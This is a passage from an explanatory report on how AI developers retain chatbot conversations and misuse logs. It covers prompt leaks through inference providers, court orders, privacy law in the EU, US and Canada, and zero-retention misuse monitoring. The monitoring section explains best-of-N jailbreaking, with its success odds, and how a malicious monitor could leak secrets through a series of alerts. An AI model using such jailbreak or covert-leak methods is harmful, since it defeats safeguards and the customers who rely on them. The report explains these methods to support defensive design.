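Other companies apparently ignored the mark. A Chinese AI lab, which Dragos did not name, opened the secret links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, and from about two-thirds of those marked ZDR or "no data collection". An automatic scanner might open a link without anyone keeping the prompt, so the visits alone don't prove that the lab stored the text. But twenty-four days after Dragos sent one prompt, somebody posted its link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had disclosed only the first eight characters of that link, so the person who posted it must have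 had a copy of the prompt.

Some prompts pass through companies that the customer knows nothing about. *Dragos Canary Study* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that Dragos traced about 2,000 routes from customer to model, and several hundred ran through systems nobody could identify. On one marketplace, individual sellers offered models at the lowest prices and recorded whatever customers typed. One seller, on a home connection in France, took passwords from two prompts and tried them by hand. McDaniel argues that a privacy setting binds only the first company in the chain. His employer, GitGuardian, could profit from this argument because it sells software that keeps secrets out of prompts, but the traced routes support it.

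OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many providers, responded by removing three providers and withdrawing zero-data-retention (ZDR) status from 125 endpoints, which are providers' access points for particular models. According to Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, Dragos had identified some of these, and OpenRouter cut the others as a precaution. OpenRouter told customers who might be affected, but according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), it had not publicly named the three providers by 1 December.

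The study probably understates the problem, because it could not have detected a thief who copied a prompt without touching the bait. The study gives customers a strong reason to distrust a zero-data-retention (ZDR) label when their data passes through several companies. It is weaker evidence about direct contracts with a developer, because fewer companies handle the data.

Conversations also leak through people and programs that a company has allowed to access them. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes people reading ChatGPT users' prompts, some of them sensitive, to improve OpenAI's models. Cox's outlet saw real prompts and leaked internal documents, so some users' words had reached the press. Reviewers of suspected misuse read different conversations for a different purpose, but each extra reader could pass them on.

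*Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker* (Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) examined the websites and apps of nine AI services. Several sent prompts, chat titles or screenshots to outside advertising and tracking companies, often with an identifier that could link them to the user. Some put conversations at web addresses without access controls, so the trackers could read them in full. A shorter retention period would not have prevented this, because the services sent the data while the user was still typing or reading.

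### Courts and police

A judge can suspend a developer's deletion schedule. In the copyright case that The New York Times brought against OpenAI and Microsoft, the newspaper wanted evidence that ChatGPT reproduced its articles. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* dates the court's first preservation order to May 2025. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) quotes the requirement that OpenAI "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". For about four months, chats that users deleted disappeared from their screens but stayed in OpenAI's storage.

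OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025. It still had to preserve the data it had already set aside, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). A conversation that someone in Ohio deleted in June could therefore remain in storage, but OpenAI no longer had to keep one deleted in Paris the same day. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) explains that the order did not cover customers with zero data retention (ZDR). One of the clearest benefits of not storing conversations is that a company has none to preserve if a court orders it to.

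In November 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, went further and ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs a random sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with names and other direct identifiers removed. OpenAI objected that more than 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the case, but the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order in January 2026. As with the payroll email, the remaining text can still reveal who people are, and researchers have identified individuals in other supposedly anonymous data.

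Both orders concerned ordinary chats, which the plaintiffs wanted to search for newspaper text, not crimes. Nothing in the reasoning would exempt a misuse log if its contents mattered to a lawsuit. Prompt deletion would protect the people in the log if it happened before the order arrived, but it can cause trouble for the developer. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that in July 2026 the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI for, among other things, deleting ChatGPT logs. The main dispute was still awaiting a ruling in November (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*), so lawyers may keep the chats for some time.

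Police can obtain conversations without going through the developer. The Washington Post found a dozen recent legal proceedings over two years in which chatbot conversations entered public court records. In many of them, investigators took the transcripts from users' own devices, as Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Know Your Secrets* (2026) notes. They could have done so even if the developer had deleted its copy the same day.

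In other cases the police go to the company. Forbes reported in October 2025 on a US warrant for OpenAI's records about a man whom federal agents suspected of running child-abuse websites. He had told an undercover agent that he used ChatGPT and had shared some of his prompts. The prompts were harmless, and in one he asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met a character from Star Trek. Nothing in them would have led a classifier to flag them, so the agents were asking for ordinary records that happened to belong to a suspect. Forbes also reported that OpenAI counted 71 government requests in the second half of 2024 and disclosed data from 132 accounts. That count is two years old, and chatbots have far more users now.

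A warrant for one suspect's account exposes that person and whoever appears in the chats. A demand for everyone whom a classifier had flagged for fraud would be far more harmful. In the invented example, the police would receive about 53 innocent people for every misuser, and a detective might reasonably assume that a company had some grounds for suspecting them. Deleting cleared flags quickly would do more to prevent this than shortening the period for the whole log, because the confirmed cases are the ones that investigators most need. (Developers can also report users to the police without a demand, and whether they ever have to is a separate legal question.)

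### A new owner

A company that promises to keep conversations private can later sell them with its other assets. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented companions, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, after lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors. TechSpot reported in November that 42 state attorneys general had objected to a sale of users' chats.

In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to the court's approval. Character.AI announced that the service will continue and that user data will move to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of people under 18. The attorneys general still appear to have had good reason to object, because a company that adult users did not choose would receive the conversations in which they confided in a companion in 2024.

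These are also ordinary chats, and short retention would be hard to impose on them. People return to an AI companion partly because it remembers them, so deleting everything after 30 days would spoil the service. Users get no such benefit from a misuse log, so a developer could promise in advance to destroy it before any sale, or to transfer only the confirmed cases, without making the product worse. The buyer would be less able to recognise people whom the old company had banned, but a short list of account details would preserve most of that ability.

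### What people stop asking

A log can also do harm even if nobody steals or demands it, because people who expect someone to read their questions may decide not to ask them. In a 2016 study, the legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell abruptly in June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the US government, and then continued to decline. Reading an encyclopedia article about a terrorist group is legal and usually innocent, so many of the people who stopped were probably doing nothing wrong.

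The comparison with chatbots is imperfect because Snowden's revelations were front-page news for months, and people feared their government more than a website. Far fewer users know what an AI developer keeps. In a DuckDuckGo poll, which Tech Times UK also describes, 75% of respondents did not know that the police can demand chatbot conversations, or were unsure. One in three had told a chatbot secrets they had kept from people they trusted. DuckDuckGo sells privacy products and has an interest in such results, but they suggest that most people are not yet holding back much. They may start when a case like Character.AI's becomes widely known, and people with a lot to hide from an abusive partner or an employer would lose the most.

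Shorter retention would reassure only people who hear about it and believe it, and roughly 40% of those polled said they did not trust technology companies with their data at all. Misusers have the strongest motive to learn how the monitoring works, and they can move to models that run on their own machines. If half the misusers in the invented example left and everybody else stayed, the classifier would still flag 499,950 innocent people but catch only 4,750 misusers. Misusers' share of the log would fall from 1.9% to 0.9%.

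## What do privacy laws allow?

It is too simple to say that privacy law forbids a company to keep suspicious conversations for years, or that security concerns allow it to keep whatever helps it catch attackers. People often make one of these claims, and the hospital example is a good way to test both.

Suppose the hospital is in an EU country and a classifier has flagged the request for a false payroll email to six employees. The developer wants to keep the conversation for two years and then give it to a university team that studies fraud. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, applies even if the developer is American, because the developer offers its service to people in the EU.

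### Two years in storage

The GDPR sets no fixed retention limit. Under Article 5, a company can keep personal data only as long as its purpose requires, and it must specify that purpose when it collects the data. "Detecting and investigating breaches of our usage rules" would probably be acceptable, provided the developer tells its users about it. A regulator could reject "improving safety" as too vague, because it would cover almost any later use.

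Data minimisation then limits what the developer keeps. The developer needs the account details, the login address and the wording of the thief's requests to recognise him if he returns. It needs the employees' names only until it has warned the hospital, and could then replace them with "employee 1" to "employee 6".

Storage limitation is harder to satisfy, and Article 5 puts the burden of proof on the developer. The developer can justify keeping records for months by pointing to misusers who spread their requests over many weeks and to break-ins like those Anthropic found late in its test runs. To justify two years, it would need further evidence, such as the share of its investigations that used records more than a year old.

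The developer also needs one of the six legal grounds in Article 6. Consent won't work, because a thief can withdraw it and nobody asked the six employees. The usual ground is "legitimate interests", which involves a three-step test:

1. The company, or someone else, must have a legitimate interest in the processing.
2. The processing must be necessary for that interest.
3. The interests and rights of the people in the data must not outweigh it.

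The developer should pass the first step easily. The GDPR's recitals, explanatory passages that guide courts in reading the articles, list fraud prevention (recital 47) and network and information security (recital 49) as legitimate interests. The hospital's interest in not being robbed counts too. But both recitals cover only processing that is "strictly necessary" for those purposes, so the developer must still show necessity, which is the second step.

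There, the developer has to explain why a less intrusive option would not work. It could delete the text and keep only the login address, a score and a two-line summary. Its best answer is that, without the text, nobody could check the decision if the user turned out to be a security trainer and appealed. That is a good reason to keep the text while an appeal is possible, but a weaker one afterwards.

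The third step depends heavily on how the developer runs its log. In the invented example of 100 million users, innocent people far outnumbered misusers in the unreviewed log, but after two reviews misusers outnumbered innocent people by about six to one. A developer would probably fail the test if it kept the unreviewed log for two years, and would probably pass if it kept the reviewed one. Anthropic's two-year limit, which applies even to unconfirmed flags, is harder to defend than one that covered only confirmed cases.

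Privacy law therefore allows long retention of records of confirmed misuse, at least under Articles 5 and 6, but it comes close to forbidding long retention of flags that nobody has reviewed.

### Sensitive data and suspected crimes

Article 9 of the GDPR limits the security justification. It prohibits processing data about health, sex life, religion, political opinions and several other subjects unless a listed exception applies, and legitimate interests are not on the list. If the thief's email mentioned that one of the six employees was on sick leave, the record would contain health data. The developer would then need an exception such as explicit consent, a legal claim, or a substantial public interest that EU or national law recognises.

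The EU's Court of Justice has read this rule strictly. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), it held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them at collection, the prohibition covers the whole set if it contains even one sensitive item. Taken literally, this makes almost any store of chatbot conversations legally doubtful, since people often ask chatbots about their health. Developers can reply that they can't know in advance what users will type, but that argument is weaker once a reviewer has read the conversation and could have removed sensitive details, such as a line about sick leave.

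The same judgment limits what counts as a company's own interest. Meta had argued that it processed data partly to help the police prevent and prosecute crimes. The court held that a private company cannot, in principle, rely on that aim as its legitimate interest, because it has nothing to do with the company's business. A developer that bans a fraudster is protecting its own service, so it can still use this ground. It would struggle to justify an archive that it kept mainly in case the police wanted it one day. (Recital 50 does accept that a company may report a possible crime to the authorities in an individual case.)

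Under Article 10, a private company may process data about criminal convictions and offences only if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards. It is unclear whether a flag counts as such data. Breaking a developer's rules is not a crime in itself, and a classifier's score is not a conviction. But in *GC and Others v CNIL* (2019) the Court of Justice held that information about a criminal investigation can fall under Article 10 even if nobody is later convicted. A record labelled "attempted payroll fraud", with a named account holder and a reviewer's confirmation, is fairly similar to such information. If Article 10 applies, the developer needs a specific law to rely on, however strong its security interest.

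### Requests to delete

Anyone in the record can ask the developer to erase their data under Article 17, but whether the developer must comply depends on who is asking. If the user was the trainer and the reviewer has cleared him, the developer no longer needs the conversation and should delete it. If he was the thief, the developer can refuse if it shows that it has compelling grounds that outweigh his interests, or that it needs the record for a legal claim. The six employees have the strongest case, and the developer could usually satisfy them by removing their names. But they are unlikely to ask, because they don't know the record exists. The GDPR normally requires a company to inform people whose data it got from someone else, unless this would take disproportionate effort.

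Sharing makes deletion harder. If the developer erases a record after giving it to the university, Article 19 requires the developer to tell the university, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Researchers may refuse to delete data if deletion would make their research impossible or seriously impair it. Deleting one conversation out of thousands would rarely have that effect.

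### Giving the record to the university

The GDPR treats research more generously than most other uses. Article 5 treats scientific research as compatible with the purpose for which data was originally collected, so collecting a conversation to enforce its rules does not by itself bar a developer from using it for research. Article 5 also allows longer storage, but only for data processed *solely* for research, archiving or statistics. A developer that also used its flagged conversations to improve its models, as Anthropic's privacy policy allows, could not rely on this extension for the same copy.

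Both benefits depend on the safeguards in Article 89. The most important one requires researchers to work without identifying people if their research can be done that way. For example, a team needs only monthly counts to find out whether payroll fraud is increasing, and a team studying how thieves get a model to help needs the text but not the names. Probably no fraud study would need to know who the six employees are.

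The university also needs its own legal ground, such as a public task that national law assigns to it. If the text contains health data, the university also needs a research exception in EU or national law, and these exceptions differ between countries. The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to certain data from the largest platforms, but in this case the developer is sharing the data voluntarily.

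| Step | Full record | Pseudonymised record | Aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep for two years | Probably passes if a reviewer confirmed the misuse; probably fails if nobody did | Same rules, but easier to justify | No limit if it identifies nobody |
| Sensitive data and crimes | Needs an exception or a specific law | Same, unless the developer also removes those passages | No restriction |
| Erasure requests | Apply, with exceptions | Apply while the developer can still find the person | Do not apply |
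| Share with the university | Probably fails, since the research seldom needs names | Best prospect for studying the text | Passes |

Aggregate data falls outside the GDPR only if it is truly anonymous. A count of fourteen attempts against hospitals in March identifies nobody, but a record of one attempt against a hospital in a named town, by a former employee, may let everyone who works there identify the culprit.

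### When pseudonymised data stops being personal

Whether the university has to follow the GDPR at all may depend on a ruling about a failed Spanish bank. In 2017 the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had to decide whether to compensate former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular Español. It invited their comments and sent some, in pseudonymised form, to the consulting firm Deloitte. Several people complained that the SRB had not told them it would share comments with Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees EU bodies, agreed with them, but the EU's General Court annulled his decision. On 4 September 2025 the Court of Justice set aside the General Court's judgment and sent the case back to that court.

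The Court of Justice of the EU's *Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025) summarises the ruling. The court held that pseudonymised data is not necessarily personal data "in all cases and for every person". If a recipient has no realistic way to identify the people in it, the data may not be personal for that recipient, even though it remains personal for the sender. But the court judged the sender's duty to inform people from the sender's point of view at the time of collection, so the SRB should have told people about Deloitte whether or not Deloitte could identify them. The court also held that opinions are closely linked to the person who expresses them, so a regulator need not analyse their content or effects before treating them as information about that person.

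The case concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions. Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* points out that this regulation and the GDPR define personal data and pseudonymisation identically, so the reasoning should also apply to companies.

Removing the user's account details from the hospital conversation would not be enough. A researcher could still find the six employees with a web search, so the record would remain personal data in the university's hands. If the developer also removed the employees' names, and the researchers worked in a secure enclave under a contract that barred them from identifying anyone, the university would have a good argument that the data was not personal for it. That argument is harder to make for long conversations, because people mention their job, town and illness in passing, and the combination can identify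 them. In every case, when the developer collects conversations, it must tell users that researchers may receive them. Adding this to the privacy policy after finding a university partner would be too late for conversations it had already collected.

The EU may change some of this. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that included a new definition under which data would not be personal for an organisation that could not itself identify the person. Il Sole 24 Ore described this as in line with the court's recent rulings. The EDPS, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, objected that it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data", as White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (2026). His objection has some force, because the court ruled on one transfer and left the sender's duties intact, while a new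 definition would affect every rule in the GDPR.

The member states' governments sided with the critics. On 21 October 2026 they agreed a negotiating position, announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), that keeps the present definition and adds wording on pseudonymisation. A June draft, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), had a paragraph on what happens when someone passes pseudonymised data to a third party who can identify the people in it. This is the risk if the university shares its copy. The October position also defines scientific research and grants it some exemptions, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). These could make the transfer to the university easier.

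None of this is law yet. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, and that the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027. Negotiations over the two positions can start only after that. A developer planning its data retention today has to work with the existing GDPR and the 2025 ruling.

### The United States

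The two-year retention period would be much less of a problem if the hospital were in Ohio, because the United States has no general federal privacy law that limits how long a company may keep data. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks its own promises, so a developer that promises to delete data within 30 days must either do so or state its exceptions. California allows companies to keep data only as reasonably necessary for a disclosed purpose, but lets them refuse deletion requests where they need the data for security.

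US law has more to say about disclosure. The Stored Communications Act, part of the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, forbids companies that provide certain communication and computing services to the public to reveal the contents of their customers' communications. The exceptions include:

- the consent of the user, or of the person who received the message;
- disclosure that is necessary to provide the service or to protect the provider's own rights or property;
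- a warrant or other legal demand;
- an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury, in which the provider may go to the authorities;
- reports of child sexual abuse material to the national clearinghouse.

There is no exception for research. Protecting its own property gives the developer a better argument for warning another developer about a thief than for helping a professor study the thief. To give the university the full record, the developer would probably have to rely on consent through its privacy policy, and *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (De Mello Barreto, 2025) notes that lawyers often question whether such consent is sufficient.

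The Act is less strict about information other than contents, such as account details and login times, which a provider may give to anyone except a government body. A provider could therefore give the thief's metadata to a private university, but perhaps not to a state university, which might count as a government body. Congress passed a separate cybersecurity law in 2015 to cover the technical traces of an attack.

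All of this assumes that the Act covers chatbots, which lawyers dispute. It applies to services that let users send or receive messages, and to "remote computing services", which store or process data for the public. The argument for coverage is that a chatbot user sends text to a distant computer, which processes it and returns the result. The argument against is that the user is messaging only the company, which, as the recipient, can consent to disclosure under the Act. In 2005 a federal court in New York reasoned similarly when it held that JetBlue, an airline that had passed on passengers' data, did not provide a communication service merely because customers booked flights on its website.

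Even if a chatbot is a remote computing service, the Act protects only content that the provider holds solely to store or process it for the customer, without permission to use it for anything else. A business has a fair claim to protection if its contract rules out other uses, but a consumer who has let the company train on their chats has a weak one. If abuse monitoring also counts as another use, flagged conversations might be among the least protected. Congress is very unlikely to have intended that, since it did not have chatbots in mind when it wrote the Act.

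The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches by the government, but not by private companies. If a developer searches its logs because it wants to keep thieves off its service, and then tells the FBI what it found, the FBI needed no warrant for that private search. If the FBI gives the developer a list of names and asks it, without a warrant, to search those people's chats, the developer is probably acting as the government's agent, and a court could exclude the evidence from a trial.

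Cases between these two depend on how much the government encouraged or took part in the search, and on whether the company was searching for its own purposes. In *United States v. Rosenow* (2022), a federal appeals court considered the law that requires companies to report child-abuse material they find. It held that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching", because the companies remained free not to search. By this reasoning, a law requiring developers to scan every conversation for fraud would be much harder to defend.

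It also matters whether a person at the company has read the conversation. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the same court held that an officer needed a warrant to open images that Google's software had matched to known abuse material but that no Google employee had looked at. Other appeals courts have disagreed in similar cases. A classifier's flag is a less certain identification than a match with a known image, so police who received flagged conversations that nobody had read would have an even weaker case for opening them without a warrant.

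Congress might be able to require developers to keep records without requiring them to search. De Mello Barreto compares this to the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which made banks keep records of customers and transactions. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1974, partly because the government still needed legal process to see the records. The Court also held in the 1970s that people generally lose constitutional protection for information they voluntarily give to a third party, such as a bank.

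But conversations with a chatbot are more revealing than bank statements, and the courts have since become more protective of privacy. In 2010 an appeals court extended Fourth Amendment protection to emails stored by a provider. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Supreme Court did the same for records of a phone's location. It considered how revealing the data was, how much there was, and whether people could avoid producing it. De Mello Barreto thinks chatbot users have a strong case on the first two points and a weaker one on the third, since they choose what to type. He concludes that blanket monitoring could be unconstitutional, but that a narrower rule might be constitutional if it covered only catastrophic risks and required records to be deleted by a set date.

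### Canada

The most detailed official findings on a chatbot company's retention practices come from Canada. *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2026), published on 6 May 2026, gives the results of a three-year investigation into ChatGPT by the federal privacy commissioner and those of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta. It covers the early models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and its findings on retention are mostly about training data.

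The commissioners found that OpenAI had broken the rules on retention. When they gathered their evidence, OpenAI was still writing its formal retention policy for personal information. It had some fixed periods, including its 30-day deletion rule, with exceptions for fraud prevention and legal purposes. It kept conversations used for training for up to three years, after filtering out identifiers and separating the conversations from users' accounts. It had no retention schedule for raw text from the web. OpenAI told the commissioners that it regularly reviewed whether it still needed its training data, but gave them no internal documents to prove it.

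The commissioners reached a similar conclusion on accountability, the duty to have people and policies that make a company follow the law. OpenAI launched ChatGPT without a retention policy for the personal information involved, and the commissioners found that its failures exposed people to data breaches and other harm. OpenAI disagreed with the findings, but adopted a formal policy and a schedule for customer data, and promised quarterly progress reports. The federal commissioner, who can't issue binding orders, declared the complaint "conditionally resolved".

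The commissioners mentioned the fraud exception without criticising it or examining it closely. Their response to another OpenAI practice is more useful for the university case. OpenAI keeps retired training data in a locked archive, open to a few employees, so that it can verify past research. The federal commissioner accepted that this may be reasonable for data that OpenAI collects lawfully in future, provided that OpenAI uses the archive for nothing else, respects people's rights over their data, and regularly checks whether it still needs each dataset. A misuse archive for research could meet the same conditions. Quebec's commissioner was stricter, and recommended that OpenAI anonymise the data once it had served its original purpose, because OpenAI had not told users specifically about the later purposes.

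Canadian law also contradicts the first of the two common claims, because it sometimes requires companies to keep data. Federal guidelines call for minimum as well as maximum retention periods, and the commissioners want companies to keep information long enough for the people it describes to see it, especially after a decision about them. In British Columbia, a company that uses personal information to make a decision directly affecting someone must keep that information for at least a year. If a developer there banned the security trainer because of the payroll email and deleted the conversation 30 days later, it could be breaking the law.

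Canada's privacy laws rest largely on consent, which is their weak point. In *Some Quick Thoughts on the Privacy Commissioners' Joint Report of Findings* (2026), which concerns the training data, the law professor Teresa Scassa argues that the federal commissioner stretched "implied consent" to cover what Europe allows under legitimate interests, and that there the idea "moves closer to fantasy". It would be even stranger to say that a thief had implicitly agreed to an investigation of his own fraud, or that the six employees had consented at all. The federal law avoids this problem with specific exceptions. A company may disclose personal information to another organisation without consent to detect or prevent fraud, if asking first would defeat the purpose. It may also disclose personal information for scholarly research that can't be done without it, if getting consent is impracticable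 and the company informs the privacy commissioner beforehand. The developer could use the research exception to give the university the conversation, but it would have to explain why the team needed the employees' names.

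## Can misuse be found without the developer holding the conversations?

Under the GDPR, a developer that wants to store conversations must explain why a less intrusive method would not work. Explaining this became harder in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic each built a system that looks for misuse across many conversations while the business customer, not the developer, stores the text. Some older methods leave the text with the developer but show its staff only summaries.

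### From the 30-day rule to customer storage

Under ordinary zero data retention (ZDR), software checks each request as it arrives, and the developer then discards it. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering this for its most capable models, the Mythos class, which includes Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Businesses that wanted these models had to accept 30 days of data storage, whichever platform they used.

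Anthropic explained that some attacks are visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through. If each version independently has a 1% chance, the attacker has a 95% chance of at least one success after 300 attempts. A system that kept count could suspend the account after 20 refusals, when the chance of a success was still about 18%. A system that discards each request couldn't do this, because it has no way to distinguish the first attempt from the three-hundredth.

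Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an August risk report in which Anthropic predicted that requiring data logs would be unpopular and could hurt its business, "especially if competitors do not follow", but called the requirement essential.

Many businesses were angry. In *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026), a consultant described an "almost allergic reaction." He spoke anonymously because his company works closely with Anthropic. Some executives feared that their trade secrets would end up in a future model and reach competitors. Anthropic says it has never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission, and the June rule did not change that, so these executives seem to have doubted the company's word more than the rule.

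Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes more specific objections from regulated firms. A firm that lets another company store its data may have to notify all its own customers, amend contracts, and check that the storage meets its audit requirements. Many firms also work under rules about who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports. Anthropic let only a small group of approved reviewers read flagged conversations, and recorded every access in a log the reviewers could not alter. But these precautions don't help a law firm that may not show a client's file to outsiders at all.

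On 19 August OpenAI previewed its alternative, Private Safety Processing. It agreed with Anthropic about the problem. Aleah Houze, its head of product policy, gave the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. But OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) argued for a different remedy, in which software could connect such conversations without giving the company's staff access to the text.

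Less than two weeks later, on 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). It had designed the system with more than 100 customers and a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) described the change as a retreat after pushback from businesses.

The interim arrangement supports her reading. Until EFS was ready, Anthropic gave eligible customers ordinary ZDR on Fable 5 and 5.1, so it went without stored data from those customers a few weeks after calling such data essential. It may have judged that well-known banks posed little risk. That judgment would be reasonable, but it would also have been a reason to exempt them in June.

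Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that business customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers by 23 November. EFS was then in public beta. The 30-day rule still applies to zero data retention (ZDR) customers unless Anthropic has told them they are eligible for the exemption.

### How the two systems work

Suppose the payroll thief works at a marketing firm that has ZDR. On Monday he asks for a list of a hospital's staff, on Wednesday for a copy of its login page, and on Friday for a program that sends bulk email. Under ordinary ZDR, software checks each of these fairly harmless requests separately, and it can't compare Friday's request with the first two because they were not kept.

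With either new system, the prompts and responses go into storage that the marketing firm controls. An automated monitor reads the stored conversations together, connects the three requests and raises an alert.

What happens after an alert depends on the developer. OpenAI receives only the alert's category and severity, for example "fraud, high", which it uses to decide whether to act against the account. The firm gets the full alert and can investigate in its own records. Anthropic's monitor creates a "Safety Case", which the firm's security team collects from its storage or through an API. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the Safety Case contains no prompts or responses, so the team has to look up the conversations itself.

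| | Anthropic's June rule | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's EFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text is | With Anthropic or, on some platforms, the cloud provider | With the customer, or with OpenAI in encrypted form | In the customer's own cloud account |
| Who controls the keys | Anthropic by default; eligible customers can add their own | The customer | The customer |
| What the monitor reads | Up to 30 days of conversations | Related conversations | A "rolling window" of conversations |
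| What comes out | A flag, with the text available | Category and severity for OpenAI; a full alert for the customer | A Safety Case without the text |
| Who receives it | Anthropic | OpenAI and the customer | The customer |
| Who may read the text | A few approved Anthropic reviewers | The customer's staff, and OpenAI if the customer shares it | The customer's staff |

The EFS column describes a customer that has turned on customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review. A firm may choose only some of these options. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud, the monitor is run by the cloud company, and the data never leaves that company's environment.

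Anthropic's announcement doesn't specify whether the company receives any signal of its own. If it receives none, a customer could ignore a Safety Case and carry on, whereas OpenAI at least learns enough to close the account.

Anthropic also doesn't say how long its rolling window is. If it is only 30 days, the monitor would probably miss someone who sends one suspicious request a week, like the misuser in the earlier example. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) cites Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, who says a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information over time. This leaves open who keeps that information.

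OpenAI can keep it in some cases, because it may withdraw ZDR from particular customers. Its API guide describes two arrangements that can take ZDR's place:

- Under Private Retention, OpenAI keeps the customer's content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure. Software may examine it, but people may not unless the law requires it.
- Under Safety Retention, which is reserved for severe risks, OpenAI can store content that its classifiers flag, and its staff can read it.

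So OpenAI's promise of ZDR has a condition attached. A customer whom OpenAI seriously suspects can end up with much the same treatment as Anthropic's customers had in June, although only for flagged content. (The exception for suspected CSAM images applies here too.)

### Is a standing right to read still zero retention?

Some critics think the name EFS is misleading. MindStudio, a software company that writes about AI products, argues that EFS is closer to "zero data custody", because the customer has to store the data and Anthropic keeps permission to read it. The Stack also notes that customers must store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor.

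They are right about the name. Under ordinary ZDR, a conversation no longer exists once the developer has processed it, unless the customer saved a copy. Under the new systems, it has to exist for a while in a form that at least one program the customer didn't write can read. If the developer later changed what that program looked for, the program could search last week's conversations for it.

How much a customer gains when the developer doesn't store its conversations depends on what the customer fears. A bank worried about a break-in at Anthropic gains a lot, because a thief would not find old conversations from every bank in one place. The thief could still copy prompts as they arrived, as the thieves in the Dragos study did, wherever the conversations are stored. A customer worried about lawsuits gains less, because a court can order the customer to preserve its copy of a conversation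 even if OpenAI has none.

For a law firm, the main question may be whether it counts as disclosure when a program reads its conversations. The developer's software already reads every prompt, because the model must process a prompt to answer it, and ordinary zero data retention has always included automated checks. The new systems add a second automated reading, done later and across conversations, which is a smaller change than letting an Anthropic reviewer read the conversations.

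Encryption gives customers only limited control over how the developer uses their conversations. With Anthropic's customer-managed keys, the customer creates a key in its own cloud account and lets Anthropic use it. The cloud provider logs each use, so the customer can see when Anthropic used the key. But the monitor has to decrypt a conversation to judge it, so while the permission lasts, the customer has to trust Anthropic to run only the program it described.

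A customer can check this to some extent. Tetali, in *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by the head of OpenAI's Private Stack team, discusses two technologies that could replace some of the trust with proof. The first is confidential computing, in which a processor runs a program in a sealed area of memory that even the machine's operator can't read. Remote attestation then lets an outsider verify which program is running there. In a typical arrangement:

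1. The processor computes a hash of the monitoring program and signs it with a key that the chip's manufacturer built in.
2. The customer's key service checks the signature, and compares the hash with that of the version the customer approved.
3. If they match, the service releases the decryption key to the sealed area, and nowhere else.
4. The monitor reads the conversations there and sends out only its alert.

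The format of the alert limits what can leak. If there are 20 categories and five levels of severity, an alert can have only 100 values, or less than seven bits of information. A single letter in ordinary computer text takes eight bits. A malicious monitor could leak a password by encoding it in a long series of alerts, but the customer would see an unusually large number of them.

The customer must still decide whether the approved program is a good one. Developers update their classifiers often because attackers adapt, and every update changes the hash, so a bank must either examine each new version or trust the developer again. Tetali lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the unsolved problems. Appeals are difficult because the developer's staff must decide whether an alert was mistaken without having seen what caused it.

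### Summaries instead of conversations

Most users, unlike banks, have no cloud account in which to store their chats, so developers have tried to limit what their own staff see of these conversations. The first well-known system of this kind was Clio, which Anthropic published in December 2024 and tested on about a million conversations with Claude.

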